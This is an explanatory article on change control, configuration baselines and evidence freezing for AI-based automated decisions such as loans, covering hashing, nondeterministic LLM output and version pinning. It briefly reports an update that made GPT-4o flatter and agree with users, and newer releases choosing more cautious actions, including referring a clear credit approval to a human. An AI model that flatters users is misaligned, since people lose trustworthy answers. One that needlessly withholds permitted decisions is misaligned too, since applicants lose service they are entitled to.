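# Change control and evidence freezing for AI systems in high-stakes automated decisions

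## What can change beneath an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that decides, with little or no human involvement, matters such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit claim or release a batch of medicine. A typical system combines facts about the case, a model that turns those facts into a score, and policy rules that turn the score into an outcome. In many systems the model is learned, meaning that a training program set its internal numbers from past examples and nobody wrote instructions for its behaviour.

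The facts, model and rules behind an automated decision can all change while the decision is under way, and they keep changing afterwards. Change control, an old engineering practice with its own manuals, is an organisation's procedure for proposing, assessing, approving, testing, releasing and recording changes to the system. Evidence freezing means saving a fixed copy of the facts for one decision, as they stood at a stated time. The phrase is descriptive, and no standard defines it.

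### A loan application from Monday to Friday

A case is one matter that the system has to decide. In an invented example, a woman applies to an online lender for $15,000 on Monday. The lender's system fetches her annual income, $52,000, from a payroll data company. The model, version 4.1, estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.72. Since January, the lender's policy has been to approve loans at 0.70 or above, so the system approves hers that afternoon. She signs on Wednesday, and the lender is due to send the money on Friday.

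On Tuesday the payroll company corrects its figure. It had counted a one-off bonus as salary, and her income is $46,000. On Wednesday the lender releases version 4.2 of the model, trained on more recent loans. On Thursday its credit committee, worried about losses, raises the approval threshold to 0.75. Each of these changes, taken alone, would have turned the approval into a refusal:

| What differs from Monday | Income | Model | Score | Threshold | Outcome |
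|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $52,000 | 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Approve |
| Corrected income | $46,000 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| New model | $52,000 | 4.2 | 0.69 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| Raised threshold | $52,000 | 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Refuse |

The new model and the raised threshold each produce a flip, a case whose outcome differs between two versions of the system. A different outcome after the income is corrected is not a flip, because the facts changed and the system stayed the same.

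The corrected income is the clearest reason not to pay the loan on Friday, because the approval relied on a false figure and failed the lender's own test on the day the system made it. The new model changes no fact about the applicant. Version 4.2 may be more accurate on average, but 0.72 and 0.69 are two estimates of the same thing, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for her. Whether the threshold is a reason to stop depends on whether the committee meant it to apply to loans already approved. The committee has to state this, because otherwise a programmer will decide it by accident.

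Leaving the model unchanged does not solve this for the lender, because an outdated model catches fewer defaulters. *PDx* (2025), a study of default prediction in digital lending, compared a regularly updated model with its first release and found that the twelfth month's version caught an additional 2.2% of defaulters. Each new version reweighted the variables to follow changes in applicants' behavior.

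### A wrong outcome and an uncheckable one

Two separate harms can follow. The first is that the decision may be wrong when it takes effect. In the example, the lender pays out on Friday based on an income the applicant does not have, and she takes on repayments she may be unable to meet. A refusal can also become wrong if a correction later raises the applicant's income and nobody reviews the decision. This harm arises in the gap between decision and effect, which is four days in the example.

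The lender may also be unable to explain or check the decision afterwards, whether or not it was sound. Suppose the applicant misses payments in October and a bank examiner asks why the lender approved her. Staff open the system and find an income of $46,000, model 4.2 and a threshold of 0.75. They run the case again and get a refusal. Monday's approval followed every rule then in force, given the income figure the system had at the time, but the lender cannot show this.

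In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a creditor that turns down a consumer to give the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official comment on credit scoring systems, under which the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". A 2026 rule removed the effects test for discrimination from the regulation that implements the Act, but kept the duty to give reasons. *PDx* found that every new version reweights the variables, so a lender that refuses someone using version 4.1 and works out the reasons using version 4.2 may send her reasons that differ from those behind the refusal.

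The problem is worse when the lender rents its model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that the provider may silently update or retire it before anyone investigates. In the paper's worked example, a regulator can save only transcripts and the version names that the provider reported, and then learns that the model has already changed. The paper proposes a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Even with that link, a replay (running a past case again on the versions and evidence of the time) might not match the original result, because some AI systems give different answers to the same input.

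A reviewer has to reconstruct the policy in force at the time as well as the score, so keeping the model is not enough. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) makes this point about its own decision records. These traces are usually split between the machine-learning software, which logs details of the model's run, and the rule engine, which logs which rules fired. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that captured the whole path to an outcome. A lender that relies on standard logging should therefore expect gaps.

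### Freezing the system and freezing the case

Engineers define a fixed version of a system by declaring a baseline, which is an approved, recorded set of versions of all its configuration items. A configuration item is any part that is given a version because changing it could alter a decision. In the example, the baseline includes model 4.1, January's policy version (one dated text of the rules and thresholds), and parts that are easier to overlook. The system may decide thousands of cases on one baseline. A freeze is a period or state in which nobody may change the baseline except through a stated emergency procedure.

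Freezing a case is smaller in scope and happens more often. The lender keeps the $52,000 figure, along with its source and retrieval time, only for this applicant's decision. The figure is part of her case evidence, which is the facts and documents about a case that its decision is based on.

Neither kind of freeze can replace the other. A system freeze that week would have kept version 4.2 out, but the payroll company would still have sent its correction. A frozen copy of the income data would have let the examiner see in October what the system had used on Monday, but it would not have stopped Friday's payment. It could even have helped the payment go through if the system had used the frozen copy on Friday without checking with the payroll company again. Freezing evidence makes a decision easier to check later, but the facts still need to be checked again to establish whether the decision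 is right when it takes effect.

Practitioners use several terms for parts of this work, and the terms are not interchangeable. Investigators use "preservation" for keeping material unaltered and "chain of custody" for the account of who has held it since. People who build decision systems use "decision logs" and "governance evidence", both of which appear in *Decision Trace Schema*. A "decision record" is what an organisation stores when it makes a decision so that it can later explain and rebuild that decision, which is close to how *Record Sufficiency* (2026) uses the term. That paper also draws on earlier work about decision provenance, which follows the flow of data into a decision, and about reviewability, which is how open a decision is to later review.

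The word "evidence" is confusing because people also use it for assurance evidence, the test results and reviews offered to show that a decision system is fit for use. In safety engineering, this material goes into an assurance case, which helps someone decide whether a system may go into service. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assurance cases in terms of claims, evidence and argument. For fraud screening, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out how a manager can use randomly chosen audits of past events to decide which ranges of a fraud score the system may approve or block alone and which should stay with human reviewers. The audit results are assurance evidence, while the details of one suspicious payment are case evidence, although an audit of that payment also adds to the assurance evidence.

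A lender justifying a loan refusal needs separate evidence that its model predicts repayment and that the applicant's income figure was correct. Even an excellent validation report on the model can support only the first claim, and the applicant's payslip can support only the second.

Case evidence and assurance evidence also go out of date for different reasons. Case evidence goes out of date when the person's circumstances change or someone corrects the file. Assurance evidence goes out of date when the baseline changes, because it concerned the system as it was. Aviation is strict about this. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. By the same reasoning, good test results for version 4.1 are a reason to test version 4.2 in the same way, but a poor reason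 to release it.

### The change-control loop

Version 4.2 should have reached the lender's customers through a short change-control procedure. A data scientist proposes the replacement and explains why it is needed. Colleagues assess what it could affect, including approved loans that are still unpaid. Someone with the authority to refuse the work approves it. The team then tests the new version on past cases and sends the proposal back if the results are poor. If the results are good, operations staff release the new version and record the new baseline and when it took effect. The procedure is a loop because the next proposal starts from that record.

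The raised threshold should go through the same loop, even though it involves no programming and a committee can settle it in an afternoon. If anyone had assessed it, the question about loans approved on Monday would have come up before Thursday. The income correction does not belong in the loop because nobody at the lender proposed it or can refuse it, so the lender has to catch it case by case.

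Configuration management, the wider discipline around change control, came out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, traces it to a series of failed tests. Engineers found that a number of the failures happened because the missile on the launch pad didn't match its design. People rushing to fix problems had modified the hardware without documenting the changes. Aircraft makers already had the design freeze, after which engineers could alter a design only through a formal request, so that the factory could build something that matched it. Boeing also had a change board to make sure every affected department reviewed a change. The Air Force set up configuration control on its Minuteman missile in autumn 1959, and managers came to reject any change without an estimate of its cost and delay.

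Minuteman came in on budget and on schedule. Johnson partly credits its solid fuel, which avoided the leaks and turbines of earlier missiles, so the result can't be credited to configuration management alone. Samuel Phillips, who ran Minuteman, then introduced configuration management to NASA's Apollo programme. According to Landis in *50 Years After the Eagle Landed*, Phillips knew that the engineers there would resist it. His manual of May 1964 required a control board at each NASA centre. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, the Kennedy Space Center had difficulty applying the system to a programme already under way, and did not announce plans to adopt it until September 1965.

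### Why learned models strain the procedure

In Johnson's example of the kind of change the missile engineers had in mind, an engineer raises a subsystem's supply from 5 volts to 7, and every component that draws on that supply has to change as well. There may be many consequences, but someone with the drawings can list them. The assessment step in the loop depends on being able to make that list.

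*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, contrasts the written specification of a conventional component with that of a learned component, which is a set of training examples. That set is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, though nothing in its code referred to snow. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty in proving that a system meets its specification, because engineers largely depend on understanding how it works in every circumstance, and they seldom can when its behaviour is learned.

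A reviewer comparing versions 4.1 and 4.2 of a model has two large files of numbers and cannot tell from the differences between them who will now be refused. To find out, the reviewer has to run both versions on many cases and compare the decisions, so testing replaces much of what assessment used to do.

Because the system applies a threshold to a continuous score, a small change in the score, such as from 0.72 to 0.69, can reverse a decision. A small change in an input can do the same for anyone whose score is near the threshold. Averages don't show these reversals. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) reports a model refresh that changed 23 of 1,937 credit decisions while overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

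*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) proposes a "decision flip rate" to measure how exposed one person's decision is to refitting the model. Researchers fit the model B times, which gives B(B−1)/2 pairs of models, and calculate the share of pairs that disagree about that person at a fixed threshold. Suppose the lender refits its model ten times, and seven versions approve the applicant while three refuse her. Of the 45 pairs, 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, a rate of about 0.47. This is close to the maximum for ten versions, 0.56, which occurs when they split five to five. An applicant with a score far above the threshold would probably have a rate near zero.

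*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied models that predict reoffending and found that disagreement between equally accurate models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, so it would be a mistake to treat learned models' decisions as random. The number of rival models matters less than how far their predictions overlap. Where they disagree also matters. If the disagreements cluster around the decision threshold, an institution can write a rule for those cases, such as resolving doubtful ones in the person's favour. For the lender, that could mean honouring Monday's approval if only the model has changed, but stopping the payment if the income was wrong.

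## Listing what the decision depends on

Everyone at the lender knows about the scoring model and the approval threshold, so proposals to change them are easy to catch. Other parts of the system can change without anyone thinking of them as parts, so the lender needs a complete list of parts before it can control changes to them. NASA calls this step configuration identification and treats it as a prerequisite for the rest of configuration management. Staff cannot control changes to an item, keep accurate records of it or audit it until they have properly identified it.

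### The four activities

Configuration management has four activities. In identification, staff decide which parts are configuration items and give each one a name and a version. The resulting list becomes a baseline once someone with authority approves it. Change control, the loop described earlier, produces a file of requests with the decision on each. Status accounting keeps a current record of the approved versions, the running versions, and any approved changes not yet installed. In an audit, someone compares the running system with that record and writes down every difference.

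Suppose the lender runs its system on two servers. The credit committee approves the new threshold of 0.75, and an engineer installs it on one server, forgets the other and marks the request as complete. Half the applicants still face a threshold of 0.70, but the paperwork is in order, so only an audit of the setting on each server will reveal the error.

Under NASA's software audit requirement, *SWE-084*, project managers check that the delivered software matches its documented description (a physical configuration audit) and meets its requirements (a functional configuration audit). The lender could pass the physical audit but fail the functional one if it had installed model 4.1 correctly but never tested it on self-employed applicants. NASA advises managers to sample the records, because reading them all takes too long, and to choose auditors who have no direct responsibility for the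 product.

### Aircraft software and nuclear plants

Makers of airborne software in the United States usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the aviation body RTCA, or its 1992 predecessor. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) explain how the regulator's staff apply both. The manufacturer keeps a Software Configuration Index, which identifies the software product. It also keeps a separate index of the hardware and software used to develop the product, so that someone can reproduce that environment later.

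Before an official test, an FAA inspector verifies that the files came from the controlled library, that staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and that the unit has the right part and version numbers. For a test on the aircraft itself, the inspector either watches staff load the software or obtains the manufacturer's records, which should link the software version to the serial number of the hardware on that aircraft. The loading procedure should also give an error if the numbers do not match. These inspections happen around certification tests, but a lender that releases software every week would have to automate the same comparison.

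Nuclear engineers also compare the plant with the reasons for its design. DOE (2003), a US Department of Energy standard, defines configuration management as keeping a facility's design requirements, physical configuration and documentation consistent. Its replacement, DOE's *Configuration Management* (2016), advises operators to start this work early in a facility's life.

The design requirements matter because records and equipment can match and both be wrong. Suppose a cooling circuit needs a pump of a certain capacity, and a maintenance crew fits a smaller one. An engineer notices that the drawing doesn't match the plant and corrects the drawing. They now match, but the pump is still too small. At the lender, the committee's decision is the requirement, the policy manual is the documentation and the server setting is the plant. If an auditor found 0.70 on the forgotten server and changed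 the manual to match, the server would still not follow the committee's decision.

### The parts of an AI decision system

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems can fail because people draw the system's boundary too narrowly. In AI, they note, this means considering only the algorithm and leaving out the people, organisations and update channels that deliver the service. Srivastava (2026) draws a wider boundary in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems. His "configured system" is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and operating context. He has not tested whether the method improves decisions, but the list is useful for checking an inventory.

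The loan example needs one addition to cover all the usual parts. Suppose the lender also rents a hosted language model, which reads each applicant's employment letter and flags any conflict with the payroll figure. The system then has at least these configuration items:

| Item | How to version it | A change that staff can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code (the lender's own programs) | Revision number in a version-control system | A borrowed software library updates at the next build |
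| Weights (the numbers inside a learned model) | Release number and a fingerprint of the file | Someone saves a retrained model under the old file name |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the language model) | Numbered text file | Someone edits one word in a web console |
| Retrieval index (a searchable store of documents for the language model) | Dated snapshot, with the settings that built it | An overnight job adds new documents |
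| Tools (programs the language model can call, such as an employer lookup) | Version of each program and of its description | Someone rewords a description, and the model calls the tool less often |
| Agent arrangement (which model does which step, and in what order) | Numbered workflow file | Someone moves a checking step |
| Thresholds | Dated settings file | An engineer edits one live server |
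| Policy rules | Policy version with a start date | A definition changes in a separate document |
| Data feeds | Supplier, product version and field definitions | The supplier calculates a field in a new way under the same name |
| Safety filters (programs that block some inputs or outputs) | Version and settings | A stricter filter removes part of a letter |
| Serving software (what runs the model, and on which hardware) | Packaged copy of the software, with the hardware type | An update changes how the computer rounds numbers |

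Version-control systems store each successive state of a file and record who changed it and when. FINOS, an open-source body for the financial industry, recommends them partly because they help a firm show that the software it tested is the software it deployed. They suit code, prompts and settings, but weights and indexes are often too large, so engineers tend to store those elsewhere and keep a pointer to them in the version-control system.

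The table omits training data because it cannot affect a decision once the weights are fixed. The data still needs a version because, by the National Academies' reasoning, it is the closest thing the lender has to a specification of the model. SE-ML's *Use Versioning for Data, Model, Configurations and Training Scripts*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, also recommends versioning both training and testing data, because engineers cannot reproduce an earlier model from the code alone.

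Data feeds cause confusion because they carry case evidence, but a supplier can also change what a field means. The payroll company's correction on Tuesday concerned one applicant. If the company had instead excluded bonuses from everyone's income, it would have changed the meaning of a field, and the lender should treat that as a change to a configuration item. Either change reaches the lender as a different number, so its staff have to ask the supplier which one happened.

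An organisation can also change where it uses a system. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug maker's tool for grading manufacturing faults. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and graded every fault medium or low, including some high-risk ones. Reviewers approved the grades because each one looked plausible. Staff noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

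### "Changing anything changes everything"

The case for a long inventory goes back to 2015, when D. Sculley and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that a learned model mixes its inputs, so engineers cannot improve one input in isolation. Suppose a lender's model relies on income and rent, which tend to rise together. If the income figures become less reliable and the lender retrains the model, the new model will give less weight to income and more to rent, so even applicants whose income figures never changed will get new scores. They extended the point to training settings and data selection and called it the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything".

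The slogan is too strong for a model whose weights stay fixed. If the payroll company changes its figures and nobody retrains version 4.1, an applicant with the same inputs gets the same score. The slogan also gives a team no way to decide what to recheck. Srivastava proposes that each piece of assurance evidence carry a list of the parts it depends on, so that a change affects only the evidence that lists the changed part. Evidence without a list needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. The scheme depends on people listing the dependencies correctly, and Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme does not model a long run of small changes, each too minor to trigger a retest.

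### A baseline for the loan system

Version names alone make a weak baseline, because two different files can both carry the label "4.1". A cryptographic hash solves this by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters. Even a small edit to the file gives an unrelated string. With SHA-256, a common method, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a string that starts with d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop gives one that starts with ef537f25.

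This is the lender's baseline on Monday, with invented hashes cut to eight characters (real ones have 64):

| Item | Version | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Release 7.3 | 5b1e90c4 |
| Scoring model weights | 4.1 | a37f22d8 |
| System prompt | 12 | 0e6cb915 |
| Retrieval index | Sunday's snapshot | c2580d6f |
| Employer lookup tool | 2.0 | 91d4a7f3 |
| Agent arrangement | Workflow 3 | 6a03be58 |
| Threshold file | 0.70 | d81f4c27 |
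| Policy rules | January | 37e9a5b0 |
| Safety filter | 1.6 | f46207ca |
| Serving software | Package 31 | 82bd1e9d |
| Payroll feed | Product version 5 | 1c75f3a6 (field definitions only) |
| Credit bureau feed | Product version 9 | e09b6d42 (field definitions only) |
| Hosted language model | Provider's dated release name | None |

The lender saves this list as a text file and hashes the file to get a single identifier for the whole baseline. If Monday's result is 4f82c6e1, the lender can attach those characters to every decision it makes that day. Tuesday's income correction doesn't change the identifier, because it is case evidence. Releasing model 4.2 on Wednesday and raising the threshold on Thursday each change a line of the list, so each produces a new identifier. The lender has to write the list in the same order and format every time, because the same parts listed differently would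 produce a different identifier.

Matching SHA-256 hashes show, for practical purposes, that two files are identical. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and nobody has published two different files that share one. The cyclic redundancy check, which the FAA gives as an example of a test that software has loaded correctly, is weaker. It detects accidental damage, but someone can deliberately alter a file so that it still passes.

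A badly trained model has a hash like any other, so a matching hash is not evidence that the model works well. It is also not evidence that anyone approved the file, because an engineer who can replace both the weights and the entry in the list can make them match. The lender should therefore keep the list where the people who install files cannot edit it. A server may also still be running an older model from memory while the approved file sits unused on its disk. The lender can reduce that risk by programming the server to compute the hash as it loads the file and not start if the hash differs from the baseline.

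A model file's hash can change even when every score stays the same, for example because saving the model again altered a date inside the file. The lender still has to investigate, because the hash doesn't show what changed or how much.

### Detecting unauthorised change in medicine manufacturing

The European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicine inspectorates, have drafted rules for AI in medicine factories. Their *Annex 22* covers certain types of model that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under clause 10.2, a manufacturer should put a tested model under configuration control before using it, and "effective measures should be used to detect any unauthorised change". The clause doesn't prescribe a method, but a manufacturer could meet this requirement by comparing hashes each time the model loads, as long as someone receives the alarm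 and has the authority to stop the system.

Under clause 10.1, the manufacturer should put the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control, including any physical objects that the model takes as input. Suppose a factory uses a camera and a model to inspect vials for cracks, then switches to a supplier whose glass reflects more light. The images change, but a hash check will not catch this because the hashed files are the same. The purchasing department therefore has to know that glass is a configuration item. Under clause 10.3, the manufacturer should also monitor the model's performance regularly, and the draft gives a change in lighting as an example of what monitoring might reveal.

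The text may still change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions for an expert workshop that month, including whether the annex needs its own wording on tampering or whether Annex 11, on computerised systems, already covers it. The agency also asked how manufacturers can track changes when their AI comes from a cloud supplier.

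### Parts that somebody else holds

The lender has the same difficulty with its hosted language model. It cannot hash weights it has never seen, so it records the release it asked for, the release name the provider returned and the settings it sent, all of which rely on the provider's word.

The lender can gather its own evidence by keeping a fixed set of old employment letters, sending them to the model every morning and comparing the answers with saved ones. According to Srivastava, 299 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, and it takes 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. A daily test of 300 letters could therefore easily miss a change that affects one applicant in a thousand. The figures assume that the old letters resemble the new ones. Some hosted models vary their answers even when nothing has changed, so the lender has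 to measure that variation before it can treat a difference as a warning.

A fixed test works less well for the credit bureau, which supplies applicants' borrowing histories, because those histories change from day to day. The lender can hash the bureau's published field definitions and monitor the incoming figures in aggregate. If the average number of open accounts per applicant jumps from 5.2 to 6.8 overnight, the bureau may have started counting a new kind of credit, or a burst of advertising may have attracted different applicants. The lender cannot tell which from its figures alone.

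The best remedy is a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes in advance and provide sample records produced under both the old and new methods. The lender can then run its model on both sets before the switch. If the supplier refuses, the lender can record only the date its own checks first showed a difference, and the change may have begun earlier.

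## Keeping the model the same

An examiner asks the lender whether its hosted language model, which reads employment letters, is still the same as it was on Monday. A yes could mean any of these:

| Claim | What it means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are fixed | The numbers inside the model are the same as before | The same letter gets a different answer on a second run |
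| The version is pinned | The lender asks for one dated release, not for a name that always points to the newest | The provider alters the software around the model, or retires the release |
| The output is repeatable | The same letter always gets the same answer | The answer is wrong every time |
| The output is correct | The model flags a conflict when the letter and the payroll figure really disagree | The next release misreads the same letter |

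Staff who have secured one of these properties often assume they have the rest, and repeatability is especially easy to mistake for quality. A program that approves every applicant is perfectly repeatable. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Henry Han describes a small language model that approved all 32 of the real credit applications it was given.

### Why fixed weights can give different answers

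A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the software goes through the same steps:

1. The model calculates a score for every token it knows, based on the letter and on whatever it has written so far.
2. The software turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. This is called sampling.
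4. The chosen token joins the text, and the steps start again.

Suppose an employment letter states a salary of $52,000 "including discretionary payments", and the model assigns a probability of 0.58 to the answer "consistent" and 0.42 to "conflict". If the answer is sampled, about 42 in every 100 runs will produce "conflict", even though the letter and the weights are the same each time.

A setting called temperature controls how much the random draw matters. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42 unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares them, which gives 0.34 and 0.18, or 0.66 and 0.34 after rescaling. At zero, it always takes the most likely token. Engineers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, to repeat the same draws.

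Han measured how temperature and seed settings affected the consistency of decisions by Llama 3.2, an open model, using a version with three billion weights on a local machine. The model decided 32 invented financial cases five times each, with eight cases each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. At temperature zero, it always chose the same action for a given case. With no temperature set and a different seed for each run, 91.2% of runs gave the most common action for their case. With neither temperature nor seed set, the figure was 83.1%.

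Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's output repeatable, because of how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for each token, so rounding differences can still affect its output.

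The order of the additions changes because of other customers' requests. A provider's server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, since handling them one at a time would leave most of the chip idle. The software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The lender's letter might share a batch with two other requests at night and sixty at noon, and its scores would then differ in their last digits. This is harmless unless two tokens have almost the same score. In that case, the other token can score higher, and all the text after it may differ too.

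Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the software so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

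Running a model locally doesn't by itself remove the problem. Han also ran a Llama model with eight billion weights locally at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time, but only about 97% of pairs of runs matched word for word.

To get identical answers to identical letters, the lender needs the same weights and prompt, a temperature of zero or a fixed seed, and serving software that adds numbers in a fixed order on the same type of hardware. A customer of a hosted model controls the prompt and perhaps the temperature, but can still reduce the variation by running each letter five times and taking the majority answer. If the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority will match that answer 99% of the time. For the letter whose two answers have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, five runs raise the figure only from 58% to 65%, at five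 times the cost, so a letter like that should go to a person.

### Running the weights, pinning a release or taking the newest

The lender has the most control if it runs the weights itself. It can hash the file as it does for its scoring model, store the serving software alongside it and run both again years later. Storage is cheap, since eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. Computing is the larger expense. If a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour (an invented price), keeping one running all year costs about $26,000, not counting a spare or staff to maintain it, whereas the provider of a hosted model charges only for the letters the model reads. The lender also has to install security fixes, each of which changes the serving software. It can run the weights itself only if the model's maker releases them.

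Pinning a hosted version is cheaper than running a model locally, but gives less assurance that the model will stay the same. Han ran the 32 cases ten times each on a dated release of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, and 319 of the 320 runs gave the usual action for their case. The small Llama model on the local machine gave the usual action in all 320 runs. This comparison does not establish that hosting caused the deviation. Han presents it as a counterexample, not an estimate, and notes that one case in 32 is indistinguishable from chance. The two set-ups also used different models, and 320 clean runs, even if they were independent, would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 1%. The result does show that a pinned version at temperature zero can give different answers to the same case.

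Providers can also withdraw the settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects requests for temperature zero with an error that calls the setting "deprecated", and Anthropic never offered customers a seed. Han found one deviation in 960 runs under the default settings. In that run, the model referred a clear credit approval to a human, citing a single late payment. A reviewer who saw only that run would have had little reason to object.

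Providers also retire pinned versions. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 Preview from developers, and did so on 14 July. Han gives the example of a bank examiner who asks about a loan refusal six months later. Both notice periods would have run out by then. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to run them for customers.

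Retirement is at least visible. Brian Drapeau, writing about medicine factories, is more worried about changes that the customer never sees. As Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out, a provider can change the system prompts, safety layers and supporting infrastructure on its own schedule, so control over the model "becomes contractual before it becomes procedural". For the lender, a useful contract would do several things:

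- give more notice of retirement than the lender needs to test a replacement, with both releases available in the meantime
- cover changes to serving software, safety filters and available settings as well as to weights
- let the lender pay to rerun old cases for a stated period after retirement

A small lender may not get these terms. If so, it can avoid using the model for decisions it would have to reconstruct, which is close to Han's advice to delegate less or serve the model locally.

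The remaining choice is to use the name that always points to the newest release. The lender then gets improvements at once and never has to plan a migration, but the provider decides when the lender's baseline changes. Han tested how this could affect past decisions by running the 32 cases three times each on four dated Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release recovered the original action in every case, a score of 1.000. The score then fell to 0.906, or 29 of 32 cases. Every changed action was more cautious than the original, such as "hold" instead of "buy".

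The cases that changed under the third release were not the same ones that changed under the fourth, so a manager watching only the total would have missed some of the changes. Random variation is probably not the main cause, given how rarely Opus 5 deviated from its own usual answer. But the cases are invented and few, and a release can bundle several changes, so Han doesn't attribute the shift to any one of them. Han also doesn't claim that the newer answers are worse. Anthropic had openly dated the releases, so the study is not evidence that a provider secretly replaced a model.

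### Changes behind an unchanged name

Providers have documented cases in which their service changed without a new version name. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. One began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from the software that picks the most likely tokens.

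The fault was in the servers, not the weights, so pinning would not have helped because the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem at first, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The lender would also have had trouble detecting it, since a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only two or three of the 300 old letters it sends each morning, and possibly none.

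On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model inside ChatGPT and unintentionally made it noticeably more eager to flatter and agree with users. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and a trial with some users had gone well, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. ChatGPT's users could not pin the earlier version, so a bank's staff who used it that weekend to summarise loan files would have had a different assistant on Friday than on Monday.

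Such changes can be misread. In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June releases of GPT-4. Asked whether 500 numbers were prime, the March release got 97.6% right and the June release 2.4%. Newspapers reported that the model was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they also tested numbers that weren't, they found that the March release nearly always answered "prime" and the June release nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could tell primes from other numbers. The June release's code had also scored lower in the study, largely because the model had begun to wrap it in formatting marks.

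The critics were right that the test did not show a loss of ability, but the study did find a change that matters for change control. Software that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have broken in June, however good the code was. The lender's system could fail in the same way if it looks for the word "conflict" and a new release tends to write "discrepancy" instead.

### Detecting a changed endpoint

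The lender's morning test of 300 old letters needs an alarm level that allows for ordinary variation. Suppose that in a quiet month, an average of 6 letters (2%) each morning get an answer that differs from the saved one. If each letter varies independently at that rate, the standard deviation is the square root of 300 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2.4. The lender could set its alarm at 14 differences, a little over three standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would set it off about once a year.

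The lender should also note which letters changed. Six differences mean little if they are in letters that have always been doubtful. If they are in letters that have never varied before, the lender has reason to call the provider, even though the total hasn't changed.

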